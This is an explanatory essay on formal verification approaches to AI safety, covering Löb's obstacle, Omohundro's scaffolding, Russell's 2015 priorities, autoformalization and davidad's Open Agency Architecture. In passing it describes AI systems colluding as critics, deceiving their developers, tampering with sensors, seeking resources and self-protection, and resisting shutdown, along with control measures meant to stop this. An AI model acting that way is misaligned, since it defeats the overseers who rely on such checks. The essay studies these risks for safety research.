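T can't prove even a statement as modest as "if T proves φ, then φ" unless T also proves φ. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory that includes arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ, and add "φ is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove φ, because otherwise φ would be true. But if T does not prove φ, then adding "φ is false" to T causes no contradiction. The enlarged theory has therefore proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. This means that "φ is false" contradicts T, so T proves φ.

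The obstacle is that Löb's theorem prevents the parent from trusting all the successor's proofs without seeing them. The parent can still accept a particular proof. If the successor provides its proof that b is safe, the parent can check each line and then has its own proof. If the successor had only ten possible actions, the parent could examine all ten in advance. Some safe actions have no proof of safety, but that is a separate limitation, and an agent can usually skip those actions. The Gödel machine seems to face the same obstacle as the parent whenever the value of a rewrite depends on later rewrites that it can't yet foresee.

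One way around the obstacle is to give the parent a stronger theory than the successor. If the parent's theory is T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses T alone. But each generation can then prove less than the one before, which is hardly self-improvement. A machine that starts with five such assumptions, stacked on top of each other, can build five generations before it runs out of them.

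Another approach is to give up certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents approve their successors. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility, so this work was still at an early stage twelve years after the Tiling Agents paper.

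The Löbian obstacle matters less for guaranteed safe AI, where people decide which theory to trust and a checker examines each proof separately. Löb's theorem allows this. The obstacle would return if people let a system approve its successors without checking the proofs.

### Omohundro's scaffolding

Steve Omohundro shared MIRI's view of what powerful systems would do by default. His journal article *Autonomous technology and the greater human good*, from about 2014, argues that rational systems tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, replicate and become more efficient, whatever their goals. He thought the computing infrastructure of the time would be vulnerable to unconstrained systems with these drives.

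In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, Omohundro (2013) proposed building up to powerful systems in stages. He named the strategy after the temporary structures that support a building during construction. People would begin with systems so limited that formal methods can prove them safe. These systems would then help people design and verify somewhat more powerful ones, and so on.

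A first stage might be a program that searches for proofs on one isolated computer and stops after an hour. Its developers would have to prove that it never uses another machine and always stops on time. Suppose it then designs a better proof searcher and proves that the new one obeys the same limits. People can run the new program once a small checker has confirmed this proof. No program has to rely on another's unseen proofs, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise.

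The plan is sensible for tools of this kind, but it gets harder as the systems become more useful. Limits on running time and hardware are easy to state because they concern the machine itself. If a system designs medicines, people also care what the medicines do to patients, and a proof that the program stopped after an hour doesn't show that. The later stages need a model of the world and a specification of harm, which the early stages don't provide.

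Someone else might also build an unconstrained system before the scaffolding is finished, so Omohundro's article discusses how to stop harmful systems. He returned to the subject with Tegmark in their 2023 paper. His main contribution to the later framework was the idea that limited AI systems could do much of the work of verifying stronger ones.

### Who verifies the verifier?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, objected to the whole approach. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016), he argued that verification leads to a regress. A proof gives assurance only if something checks it, but the checker, whether a person or a program, can make mistakes. It therefore needs a second checker, which needs checking too.

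His later paper *On Controllability of AI* concludes that people can have only probabilistic confidence in a proof or a program, and that their ability to verify intelligent agents is "at best limited". It quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, who had written about Friendly AI that terms like "provable safety" "should not be misunderstood as offering 100% guarantees", because nobody can be certain that their formal reasoning is free of errors.

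The usual reply is that the last checker in the chain can be very small. In the major proof assistants, which are programs for writing and checking formal proofs, a short piece of code called the kernel checks every step. As Szegedy (2019) explains in a draft of his paper on machine translation of mathematics, programmers can add components of any complexity around the kernel without risking correctness, because only the kernel can declare a theorem proved. People can carefully read a few hundred lines of code, and they can also write a second kernel independently and run both.

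This reply greatly reduces the doubt but does not end the regress. The kernel still runs on a processor, and as the Linux proof checker Keel shows, proving that a checker's running code matches its description can take tens of thousands of lines. People also cannot prove the kernel's logic consistent within that logic, for the reason Gödel gave. They rely on it because mathematicians have used it for a long time without finding a contradiction. A bug in a well-tested kernel is probably among the least likely ways for an AI system's safety to fail.

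*On Controllability of AI* also cites a different worry, raised by Gerwin Klein, who led the verification of the seL4 operating-system kernel. Klein argued that if a system can behave in truly unexpected ways, then by definition nobody can verify that it is safe, because nobody knows what it will do. This seems too strong, because a chess program can surprise its programmers with every move, and they can still prove that it only makes legal ones. But they can't prove that it will play well against an opponent they know nothing about. Klein's point therefore applies to requirements that depend on how the surprising behavior turns out in the world, which include many of the requirements people care about.

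### The 2015 research priorities

In 2015, Russell and colleagues published an article on research priorities that brought the two lines of work together. It was the basis for an open letter with over 8,000 signatures. The article lists the verification of self-modifying systems as a long-term problem, and notes that because of Gödel's theorem, a powerful formal system can't gain assurance about a similar one "in the obvious way". For nearer-term systems, it discusses formal methods.

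Russell and colleagues distinguish verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). They give the general form of a verification theorem as "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." A system with such a proof can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong requirement. An example of the first error is assuming that a wet road is dry, and an example of the second is rewarding the vacuum cleaner for collecting dirt.

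People can try to prove the theorem, but they can't prove that ψ is what they want, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "beneficial" to compare it with. Russell and colleagues add that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code. This is the main reason the later framework makes the specification a separate component, with its own methods and ways of going wrong.

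They did think verification had advanced a great deal. Their main example was Klein's seL4, a complete kernel that its developers had proved to match a formal specification. They hoped engineers could build AI systems on such verified software, and then verify the AI designs too, by combining guarantees proved for separate modules. A designer might use separate modules to predict the world, score outcomes and choose actions.

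The correctness of ordinary software depends on a known machine, whereas a robot acts in surroundings its designer only partly understands. Russell and colleagues suggest that it may be practical to prove, without modeling the real environment, that a system acts correctly given what it knows. However, such a proof does not cover cases where the system is misinformed.

They were less hopeful about the guarantees that learning theory offers. In a standard result of this kind, a learner chooses, from N possible rules, one that fits all of its n training examples. Its error rate is then at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

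n ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Even a tiny neural network with a million on/off settings has N = 2^1,000,000 possible configurations. The formula then requires about 693 million examples for 99% confidence that the error rate is below one in a thousand. The result assumes that the examples are independent and have the same mix of cases that the system will face in use. Russell and colleagues call such conditions "somewhat unrealistic" and the sample sizes "prohibitively large".

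In the longer term, they wanted a theory linking formal specifications to physical states of affairs, which might make it possible to show rigorously that a system cannot take certain kinds of action. The world model in the 2024 paper has nearly the same purpose, but in 2015 the theory was only a proposed research topic.

### Verified AI and the self-driving car

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry went into much more detail a year later. They started from the three inputs of ordinary verification (the system, its environment and the required property) and identified five difficulties that arise when part of the system learns.

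| What is hard | Why | What they propose |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the environment | Nobody can list every variable in city traffic | Find assumptions that suffice for the proof and that the system can monitor while running, and collect data to improve the model |
| Writing the specification | Nobody can define "human" for a camera | Specify the behavior of the whole system, and use numerical requirements as well as yes-or-no ones |
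| Modelling a system that learns | A network has many parameters and may keep changing | Use simplified models that keep track of the network's uncertainty |
| Computing an answer | For many such systems, no program can answer every question | Generate tests at random within formal limits, and compute quantities as well as yes or no |
| Designing a system to be correct from the start | No theory covers combinations of learned and ordinary parts | Train components on counterexamples, and combine proofs at design time with checks at run time |

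Their main example is a self-driving car that must keep a minimum distance from every object while moving. This rule does not specify how the learned component that recognises objects should behave.

A simple calculation shows how a proof about the car might work. Suppose the car travels at 15 metres per second, takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It covers 7.5 metres before braking and another 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 metres while braking. To stop 2 metres short of a stationary obstacle, it must detect the obstacle at least 28.25 metres away. So the car meets its specification if the brakes work as assumed and the learned component detects every obstacle in its path at least that far away.

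The proof now assumes that the component never misses an obstacle within 28.25 metres. This moves the difficulty from the specification to an assumption about a neural network, but the change is still useful because reporting anything solid in the way is a much simpler requirement than telling humans from other objects.

To support monitoring, Seshia and colleagues want designers to find the weakest assumptions that are enough for the proof, in a form that the system can check efficiently as it runs and ideally explain to a human operator. A car can measure its own speed and braking. It can't directly check whether it has missed an obstacle, but it might compare its camera with a radar and treat any disagreement as a warning.

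For cases where an assumption fails, Seshia and colleagues point to an existing technique called Simplex, which pairs a complex, error-prone module with a simpler, formally verified backup that can take over. They think it will be "difficult, if not impossible" to design many AI systems, including self-driving cars, to be correct in advance, so the backup is essential to their proposal. The backup resembles Carey's suggestion for the off switch, where the proof would cover only a small module that can override the rest of the machine.

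They also recommend models in which the probabilities are uncertain. Suppose a car crashes if the driver ahead brakes suddenly and the car's own response fails, and that the response fails once in a thousand times. If the driver brakes suddenly with probability 0.1, the risk of a collision is 0.0001. But if the data only show that this probability is between 0.05 and 0.2, the proof has to use 0.2, which gives a guaranteed upper bound of 0.0002. This bound holds for every model consistent with the data, so it is close to what the 2024 paper means by a quantitative guarantee.

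Seshia and colleagues presented all this as a direction for research and reported that extracting monitorable assumptions had worked only "in simple cases". They published a journal version, *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, in the July 2022 issue of *Communications of the ACM*.

### Verification with data

Jeannette Wing, a computer scientist at Columbia University, wanted to verify a wider range of properties. Her article *Trustworthy AI*, which appeared in the same journal in October 2021, covers fairness, robustness and privacy as well as safety. Her slides for an April 2022 keynote of the same title cite research on misleading an image classifier and newspaper investigations of software that scored defendants and job applicants. She asked how people could have the benefits of AI while dealing with cases like these.

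Wing adapted the usual scheme to machine learning by writing D, M ⊨ P, where M is the trained model, P is the property and D is the process that generates the data M will receive. For a model that decides on loans, P might be the requirement that it approves equally qualified men and women at rates within one percentage point of each other. Whether M satisfies P depends on who applies, so a bank could prove the property for last year's applicants and find that it fails when a new advertisement attracts different ones.

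So the proof has to include a claim about data that nobody has seen yet. If D describes the future too narrowly, the proof won't apply to it, and if D allows almost anything, M probably won't satisfy P. Seshia and colleagues face the same choice when they model traffic. Wing's version shows that the problem extends beyond machines that move about in the physical world, so the world model in a safety proof may have to describe people and institutions.

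### Szegedy's plan to translate mathematics

All these proposals require far more formal writing than people have time for. Christian Szegedy, then at Google, gives the example of the Kepler conjecture, a statement about the densest way to stack spheres. Writing its proof in a form a computer could check took over 20 person-years.

Szegedy (2020), in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that AI should learn to read ordinary language and turn it into a formal version that a machine can verify, which he calls autoformalization. He was thinking mainly about mathematics and general reasoning, but his 2019 draft also describes a system that would take a description in plain language and produce a formal specification, a program and a proof that the program meets the specification, all of which are needed for guarantees about AI systems.

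The draft starts with a simple design, which has a translator and a theorem prover:

1. The translator reads a statement from a mathematical text and produces several possible formal versions.
2. The prover tries to prove or refute each version.
3. The system keeps a version that is provable but not trivial, and adds it to the training data.
4. Both parts train on the larger collection and move on to more text.

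The two parts should improve each other. A better prover can fill larger gaps in the arguments that people write, and a better translator gives the prover more material. Szegedy explains that the same loop would not work for ordinary programming, because nothing in it reveals when a program runs but doesn't do what its description specifies. In mathematics, a mistranslated statement often turns out to be false or suspiciously trivial.

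Szegedy listed four ways the loop could fail. The first translator might be too weak to start it. The test for keeping a translation might be too lax, so that the system trains on its own mistakes and gets steadily worse. The system might produce so many unprovable statements that it stops making progress. Or it might master one area of mathematics and never move into another. He thought the weakest point was translating each statement separately, because mathematical texts rely on definitions and conventions that may appear many pages earlier or in a different book.

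Some of the components already existed. *A Promising Path To Autoformalization and General AI* (Szegedy, 2020), the slides for a July 2020 talk, reports results for a prover called DeepHOL on a library of formal mathematics. DeepHOL proved 50% of the theorems when it learned by imitating human proofs, 56% when it learned by trial and error without them, and 60% with both. It proved 70% at some point during the trial-and-error training. Szegedy suggested training the translator to translate into formal language and back, so that the result should match the original. This would reduce the need for human-translated examples.

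Two years later, in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), Wu, Jiang and colleagues, including Szegedy, found that general language models could already translate 25.3% of a set of competition problems perfectly, a result they called surprising.

### Autoformalization in 2026

Progress since then has been fast. In slides for a colloquium in February 2026, the Topos Institute (2026) describes the advances of 2025 as "amazing" and reports that autoformalization had completed a project to formalise the prime number theorem and related results. Several companies now work on the problem, including Math Inc., Harmonic, Logical Intelligence and Axiom. But according to the slides, people still checked and corrected the translations in the 2025 work and had to spell out the proofs in more detail by hand.

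The Topos Institute lists four open challenges: checking that the formal statement is the same as the original, closing the gap between what mathematicians write and what a computer needs, making sure that the proof proves the statement, and translating formal results back into readable language.

The first challenge is likely to be harder for safety specifications than for mathematics. Suppose an engineer asks for a lift that never passes a floor where someone has requested it, and the translator writes that the lift never passes a floor where it has stopped. Any lift satisfies the second rule, so the proof succeeds and the mistake goes unnoticed. In a mathematics textbook, the translator can assume that the theorems are true, so a failed proof is a sign of a bad translation. The translator can't assume that a system obeys a safety rule, because that is what the engineer wants to find out.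 If the proof fails, the system may be unsafe or the translation may be wrong, and if it succeeds, the translated rule may be weaker than the one the engineer intended.

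## The Open Agency Architecture: how the 2022 design was meant to work

Davidad (David Dalrymple) posted the Open Agency Architecture (OAA) in December 2022. It was a proposal to do for the whole world something like what Seshia and colleagues hoped to do for cars, which was to verify them, using AI systems to translate ordinary language into formal mathematics, as Szegedy had hoped. AI systems would help people write a formal model of the world and a list of things that must not happen. Other AI systems would search for a plan and prove that it avoids everything on the list before anything acted on it. Davidad took the name, and the idea of dividing the work among separate systems, from Eric Drexler, an Oxford researcher known for his early work on nanotechnology.

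### AI as a set of services

Researchers had usually pictured advanced AI as a kind of mind, a single agent that plans how to achieve its goals. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, instead described AI systems as products of research and development that perform tasks for people, such as translating a text or recognising an image. He called these tasks services.

Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI can take them over one by one. Drexler expected this to make AI technology improve faster and faster, without any system rewriting itself the way a Gödel machine does. Instead, stable systems would build other stable systems. The services would eventually cover nearly everything people want done, because one of them would be developing new services. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), his slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico, Drexler wrote that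 the "C" for "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as the "G" in AGI, artificial general intelligence.

One of Drexler's examples is translation. A translation system does better if it knows a lot of history, chemistry and psychology, so an excellent one might know more about the world than any person. But its task ends once it has turned one text into another. He argued that if developers optimise the system for quality and efficiency, it will use all this knowledge for translating. It doesn't need goals for the future of the world, and giving it some would gain its developers very little.

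He also wanted to keep the development of AI systems separate from their use. An online translator, for example, does not need to be able to build other AI systems. And if a finished product does not change, developers can test it much more thoroughly before release.

Drexler thought that even planning could be a service. A system might propose designs for an aircraft, with the costs and risks of each, and leave the choice to its clients. Its developers would train it to give good advice but not to get that advice accepted, since training it for acceptance would reward manipulation. His report warns that AI services could still strengthen bad actors or help someone build a dangerous agent.

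### Proposing, criticising and carrying out

Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, applied the same thinking to large jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug. Language models had made great progress by then, and the way people use them suggested a division of labour. A model can produce many different answers to one prompt, and people throw most of them away. Drexler's model has four kinds of work:

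1. Several generative models receive a goal as a prompt and propose different plans.
2. Independent critics compare the plans and help to select one.
3. Various agents carry out the plan in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget.
4. Independent monitors check the results, and people revise the plan.

For a factory, one model might propose a site beside a river, and a critic might point out that the river floods. Drexler contrasts this division of work with a "unitary" agent, which does everything itself and whose goals and plans may be hidden. In an open agency, the plan must be in a form that other components can act on, so people have a fair chance of reading it too. Drexler adds that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. He does not object to unitary agents for narrow jobs such as driving a car or playing a board game.

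The individual systems only have to do roughly what people intend, because the arrangement limits the damage when one of them fails. If three critics each miss a dangerous plan 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only 0.1% of the time, but if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all three will miss it 10% of the time.

That matters because Drexler's components are roles, and one very capable model could in principle fill all of them. As he puts it, "division of labor does not imply division of competence". A critic might then approve a flawed plan because it shares the proposer's blind spot, or because the two are colluding. Drexler argued in 2019 that collusion between AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt.

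### Drexler and davidad at Oxford

Kolly and Segerie report that the design's name came from Drexler's model, "along with many high-level ideas". Their explanation of the design, *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, was published in April 2023 and proofread by davidad. But davidad used the name in public before Drexler posted his model, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* on 20 December 2022. Drexler's post followed in early 2023, and readers were linking to it by 23 February.

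Dalrymple and Drexler were colleagues at Oxford. According to his CV, Dalrymple was a research fellow from 2021 to 2023 at the Future of Humanity Institute, which had published Drexler's 2019 report. Dalrymple first worked on metaethics, hoping to align AI with moral truth "in case that exists", and then moved to the safety engineering that became the OAA.

It is hard to say who contributed which detail, but some of Drexler's influence is clear. Davidad describes several of his components as "AI services", which is Drexler's term. He also found Drexler's arguments about collusion convincing for large, carefully arranged groups of systems. But he agreed with Yudkowsky that when only two systems face each other without constraints, as in a debate, collusion becomes nearly certain as they approach superintelligence.

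*Open Agency Architecture*, a wiki entry by Lakin, Leventov and niplav on the forum LessWrong, credits the proposal to Drexler and davidad, among others. Sharing the credit seems fair for the division of labour. But Drexler's model has no formal world model, no proofs and almost no mathematics, and davidad's design depends on all three.

### The question behind the design

Davidad wanted to answer a question he had posed in an earlier post, *AI Neorealism*, about the best strategy for building an AI system that would help people "ethically end the acute risk period" without creating catastrophic risks worse than those they already faced. The acute risk period is the time during which someone's AI could cause a catastrophe that humanity never recovers from.

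In the post's *Threat Model* section, davidad describes five kinds of catastrophe. People could use AI to destroy the world or take it over permanently. An AI system could do the same on its own. AI systems could gradually buy up nearly all the means of production through transactions that each look innocent. They could become so persuasive that people reliably adopt their goals. Militaries with AI weapons could strike first because neither side can credibly promise not to. A system that prevented all five would have to be very powerful, so it would itself be dangerous unless people had strong reasons to trust it.

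Davidad doubted that test results could provide those reasons. Suppose a thousand possible neural networks would all get the same score in training. He assumed that, by bad luck, training would produce the most dangerous of them. A high score is then weak evidence of what the network will do in a new situation. He concluded that developers need guarantees about the particular network they have trained, and that these guarantees must hold outside the training conditions. Model checking, which SPIN applied to the lift, was one of his examples.

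The question is also narrower than the one Russell started from, which was how to build a machine that serves everything people value. Davidad thought people would eventually need such a machine, or something like it. He designed the OAA as a stopgap because he thought theory was advancing too slowly to produce one before others built dangerous AI.

The plan also had to suit the individual preferences of enough of the people who decide how AI develops for them to carry it out together. Davidad was optimistic about such negotiations at the time. He has since given up on the world coordinating in this way, according to the show notes for *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

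### Keeping the model separate from the plan

Developers often train a single network to turn observations directly into actions. Such a network mixes what it has learned about the world, its goals and good strategies together in its numerical settings. Davidad wanted to separate three activities: describing the world and what people want from it, planning from that description, and acting in real time. His precedent was MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a model of its game. He remarked that MuZero could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go, so the separation need not make a system weak.

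Anyone can learn the rules of Go, but no human understands the best strategies. Davidad thought the same division could work for the real world. People would have to understand the world model fully, in the sense that scientists collectively understand existing science, and they would leave out whatever they couldn't understand. The strategy could be incomprehensible as long as a checker had proved what it does in the model.

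Davidad called the post an early draft, and he was less sure of the individual components than of the overall shape. Kolly and Segerie made the draft much easier to follow by arranging it in four steps (understand the problem, devise a plan, examine the solution and carry it out) and starring each essential component. In March 2024, Davidad marked his post as largely outdated by his Safeguarded AI programme.

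### Writing down the world

Before any modelling starts, an agenda-setting system helps representatives of the people involved agree on which principles and outcomes are negotiable. In Kolly and Segerie's version, it also recommends the next physical phenomenon to add to the model and the next moral requirement to formalise.

AI systems called modellers then write the world model, turning scientific data and human ideas into precise, purely descriptive statements of how the world works. People review these statements roughly as programmers review each other's code, and reply in ordinary language. Other modellers search for futures that the current model allows but that people would find very surprising. If the model allowed a full reservoir to empty overnight without anyone opening a gate, for instance, the reviewers would know that something was missing.

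Kolly and Segerie compare the result to a combination of Google Earth and two video games, *GTA-4* and *Kerbal Space Program*. The model has to cover many scales, from chemistry to cities, but not all at once. If a robot is doing a chemistry experiment, the model must include enough chemistry to show whether something could explode, but it usually doesn't need to simulate anything microscopic when the robot is sweeping the floor.

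To train the modellers, Kolly and Segerie suggest starting from models people have already written in PRISM, a language for describing systems that involve chance. A language model translates these into English, which is the easier direction. Developers then reverse the pairs and train the language model to produce the formal version from the English. Szegedy proposed similar training for mathematics, and a translator can make the same kinds of mistakes here.

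A world model of this size would have thousands of contributors, so davidad included a version-control system, like those programmers use to track changes to their code. It would record every edit, who approved it, where people rely on someone else's judgment, and where they have agreed to disagree.

### Writing down what people want

A second group of AI systems, the elicitors, helps people express what they want in the formal language of the world model. Kolly and Segerie give the examples of not physically hurting people and not increasing their probability of dying. Most requirements forbid something, because the aim is to avoid catastrophe, but a few describe what the system should achieve. Davidad also wanted to guarantee a minimum of good things, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living. He compared formal requirements to laws, which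 he said reduce bad behavior by drawing clear lines.

Some elicitors also search for futures that satisfy every requirement but that people would still hate. Suppose the list forbids injuring people but doesn't mention confining them. An elicitor might describe a future in which everyone is healthy, well fed and locked indoors, and people would add a requirement that rules it out.

The requirements have their own version-control system because they depend on the world model. If modellers replace the single concept "injury" with "temporary injury" and "permanent injury", someone has to rewrite every requirement that used the old concept.

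### Credal sets

Scientists often have several theories that fit the evidence and no good way to say how probable each is. Suppose there are two models of the world and two policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions from what the system has done and observed so far. The table shows the probability that each policy causes serious harm.

| | Under model 1 | Under model 2 | Average with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Worst case |
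|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1% | 20% | 2.9% | 20% |
| Policy B | 3% | 4% | 3.1% | 4% |

Someone who considers model 1 nine times as likely as model 2 will choose policy A, because its risk is 2.9%, compared with 3.1% for policy B. But this choice is sensitive to the weights. If model 2 has weight w, the risk is (1 + 19w)% under policy A and (3 + w)% under policy B, so A is safer only if w is below 1/9, or about 11%. If w is 12% instead of 10%, B is safer, and people may well have no evidence precise enough to distinguish between those two weights.

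Davidad therefore proposed to use a credal set, a set of probability distributions that all count as possible, with no weights attached. If C is the set and π is the policy, a 5% limit on harm becomes

max over P in C of P(harm | π) ≤ 0.05.

Policy A fails because its risk under model 2 is 20%. Policy B passes because its risk is never above 4%. Seshia and colleagues' example involves the same kind of calculation with a single unknown number, the probability that a driver brakes suddenly.

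The credal set also contains every mixture of the two models, because davidad requires it to be convex. The risk under a mixture lies between the risks under the two models, so one of those models is still the worst case, and a checker can ignore the mixtures.

This approach separates two kinds of uncertainty. Events have ordinary probabilities within each model, but the models themselves are not assigned probabilities, and the guarantee has to hold for the worst one. Economists call the second kind Knightian uncertainty. Kolly and Segerie give the example of share prices, where a standard formula describes ordinary movements but nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented crash. Davidad's post mostly uses the word "infra-Bayesian", from a broader theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, but he explains in a footnote that he mainly means credal sets.

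A rule against every possible failure would be useless, since physics gives even absurd accidents a tiny probability. Nate Soares of MIRI discussed this in a comment, using the example of putting two strawberries that are identical down to their cells on a plate. People would try to prove that, under every model in the set, a policy has a high probability of completing this task without any other large effect. The hope is that for any dangerous policy, at least one model reveals the danger, so the proof fails. Reasonable policies should still pass because they only have to handle events that are probable within each model.

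So a lot depends on the size of the set. If people add a third model under which policy B has a 6% risk, neither policy passes, and the system can't do anything. If they leave out model 2, policy A passes with an apparent risk of 1%. Kolly and Segerie acknowledge that credal sets help with known uncertainties that people can't quantify, but not with facts nobody has thought of. The lift's fraying cable, for example, would be missing from every model in the set.

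### Finding a policy and proving its limits

Once people have a world model and a list of requirements, they can search for a policy. Davidad proposed doing this with model-based reinforcement learning, which trains a network inside the world model instead of in the world. The requirements often conflict, so the search runs many times with different weights to give people a range of policies to choose from. For example, one run might count health twice as much as income, and another might do the opposite.

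While the network trains, a verified simulator searches for cases where its current policy could perform worst and gives them to the network as training examples. Developers already train networks on examples that other programs have designed to make them fail, but this simulator can also prove that it hasn't missed a worse case.

The simulator does this with a method called branch and bound. Suppose a policy's risk must not exceed 5% and depends on the wind speed, which ranges from 0 to 40 kilometres an hour. A quick calculation for the whole range shows only that the risk is at most 9%, so the simulator splits the range in half. For winds up to 20, the quick calculation now gives at most 3%, so that half needs no more work. For 20 to 40 it gives at most 7%, so the simulator splits this half again and gets upper bounds of 4% and 4.8%. Every part now has a bound below 5%, which proves that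 the policy meets the limit at all of the infinitely many wind speeds in the range.

A real problem would have an enormous number of such variables, and the simulator would finish in reasonable time only if it made very good choices about what to split next. Davidad wanted powerful AI systems to make these choices, and they wouldn't need to be trustworthy. If one of them suggested splitting the range at 1 instead of 20, the simulator would waste a step, but its bounds would still be correct. Davidad also considered this a very poor channel for AI systems trying to coordinate with each other or gain power in the real world, because they could affect only the running time.

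The result is a policy with a certificate. According to Kolly and Segerie, the certificate proves that the probability of the policy meeting the requirements lies within a stated interval. For policy B, it would show that the probability of serious harm is between 3% and 4%. People would only have to understand the program that checks the proof, not the network or the proof itself, and davidad wanted that program verified too.

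He argued that such a proof would cover bad behavior whatever its cause. A network might behave well in training and badly afterwards for many reasons, for instance because it learned a different goal from the intended one or is deceiving its developers. The proof covers what the network does in every situation the model allows, so nobody has to know which reason applies. Like SPIN's "yes" for the lift, it covers only the situations in the model and the requirements on the list.

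In Kolly and Segerie's account, people then examine the policy with more ordinary safety methods, such as having testers attack it or trying to interpret what happens inside the network. Davidad thought interpretation might be unnecessary if the model checking worked, but he expected at least one of the parties to insist on it.

### Choosing a policy and voting on it

Several policies may pass, and different people will prefer different ones. A program called the bargaining solver calculates how good each policy would be for each stakeholder (such as a country or company) and looks for one where no alternative would make any stakeholder better off without making another worse off.

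Suppose there are two stakeholders. Policy P is worth 8 to the first and 2 to the second, policy Q is worth 2 to the first and 8 to the second, and a compromise policy R is worth 4 to each. Tossing a coin between P and Q is worth 5 to each on average, so both should prefer the coin toss to R. Davidad therefore allows the solver to choose at random. It would take its random numbers from a public source such as drand, so that anyone can check that the toss wasn't rigged.

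A review process gives the stakeholders reports on what the chosen policy would do and how the world would develop without it. They then decide whether to deploy the policy, perhaps by a weighted majority vote, and can reject it even if it has passed every proof.

### Acting within a time limit

The deployed top-level policy works at a high level of abstraction and leaves the details to other agents. It writes a reward function for each small task and has an agent trained on that task alone. Kolly and Segerie's examples of these tasks include writing code for a program, moving something with a robot arm and talking to a patient. Each agent trains in a higher-resolution simulation of a small part of the world model.

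Many separate programs would estimate the state of the world from cameras and other sensors, and the system would combine their estimates so that no single program could easily distort the result. Davidad thought this would make it harder for the programs to collude in falsifying the data. Model checking was supposed to rule out policies that tamper with the sensors themselves.

Every agent's reward function includes a time limit. Suppose an agent earns 1 point a minute for ten minutes and loses 5 points for each minute after that until it has shut down properly. It earns the most, 10 points, by shutting down on time. Unlike the machine in the off-switch game, this agent has a reason to stop even if it is certain that people are wrong.

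Kolly and Segerie quote a description of this time limit as a "shutdown timer", not a shutdown button. The length of the limit matters because, if it is ten minutes and people notice a mistake after three, the reward function gives the agent no reason to stop for another seven. Kolly and Segerie suggest about a minute for the small agents and a week for the top-level policy, after which people could delete the policy and go back to an earlier step. In his original post, Davidad mentions "some number of decades" for the top-level policy. People might still be able to start again after a week of a bad policy, but an error in one that runs for decades could be permanent.

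The longer period fits davidad's expectation that the policy would, among other things, build planetary-scale infrastructure. During construction, he wanted to judge the policy only by the difference its actions made, so that it would not be held responsible for harm that would have happened anyway. This requires defining what would have happened otherwise, which is also the hard part of defining harm.

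Kolly and Segerie list other limits that would ideally apply. An agent might work only within a particular place or at a particular level of abstraction, or have to respect the boundaries of people and other existing things. Some decisions might require several policies to agree, as in aircraft that carry three copies of a critical system.

### How the design differs from Drexler's and Russell's

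Drexler and davidad both separate planning from acting, and both assign small, bounded tasks to the agents that act. They differ in what they require of a plan before those agents carry it out.

| | Drexler's open agency model | Davidad's architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the world | Mostly inside the models that propose plans | In a formal model that people have reviewed |
| Goals | Prompts | Formal requirements from many stakeholders |
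| Test for a plan | Independent critics compare it with others | A proof that its risks stay within limits, then bargaining and a vote |
| What acts | Various agents with budgets and schedules | A top-level policy and the short-lived agents it directs |
| Protection against mistakes | Other components notice and correct them | The proof excludes them in advance, with time limits as a backup |

Only davidad's architecture requires a formal proof. An organisation could adopt Drexler's model with existing AI systems, and Drexler points out that people already work this way when they ask an AI for suggestions and choose one. Nobody could have built davidad's architecture in 2022, but it offered a numerical limit on the risk. No number of critics can provide such a limit unless someone knows how often they all make the same mistake.

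Davidad's design also gives much more power to one component. Drexler wanted the combined effect of many systems to make catastrophic goals impossible to achieve, and he wrote that this does not require "a world-dominating AI agent". Kolly and Segerie describe davidad's top-level policy as almost like an AGI. The design is an open agency while people are modelling and planning, but once they deploy the policy, it looks more like the powerful single agent that Drexler wanted to avoid. People would rely mainly on the proof and the time limit to make that acceptable.

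Asked under his post whether this was basically Russell's provably beneficial AI, davidad said he saw a lot of similarity. He had once criticised Russell by arguing that no formal model can prove anything about the real world, but he had come to agree that good enough models were plausible. He named two differences. Russell mostly works with ordinary probabilities, whereas davidad thought a model could be good enough only if it used something like credal sets. And Russell's machine learns what people want by observing them, whereas davidad's elicitors talk to people and write down the answers in a form that anyone can inspect. Davidad thought the system would need to know very little of what people care about to get humanity through the acute risk period, which matters because learning all of it this way would be hopeless.

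## What the Open Agency Architecture assumed, and the objections of 2022 and 2023

Davidad argued that his design would work if four premises were true, though nobody had established any of them:

1. Scientific Sufficiency: it is feasible to train a purely descriptive model of the world that is accurate enough to end the acute risk period and that a group of people fully understands.
2. Deontic Sufficiency ("deontic" means concerning duties and prohibitions): there is an understandable set of features of that model such that keeping them all near zero makes an existential catastrophe very unlikely. Achieving this is also feasible with technology that science already puts within reach.
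3. Model-Checking Feasibility: it could become possible to train policies that a verified checker can prove safe relative to the model. This would have to happen soon enough that switching to the plan benefits every member of a coalition able to carry it out.
4. Time-Bounded Optimization: designers can set time limits so that even a very capable agent doesn't make its effects permanent.

He was "pretty confident" of the fourth and found the others "quite plausible", at least compared with what other long-term plans for AI safety assume. He also thought that if a premise were false, people would find out before they deployed anything.

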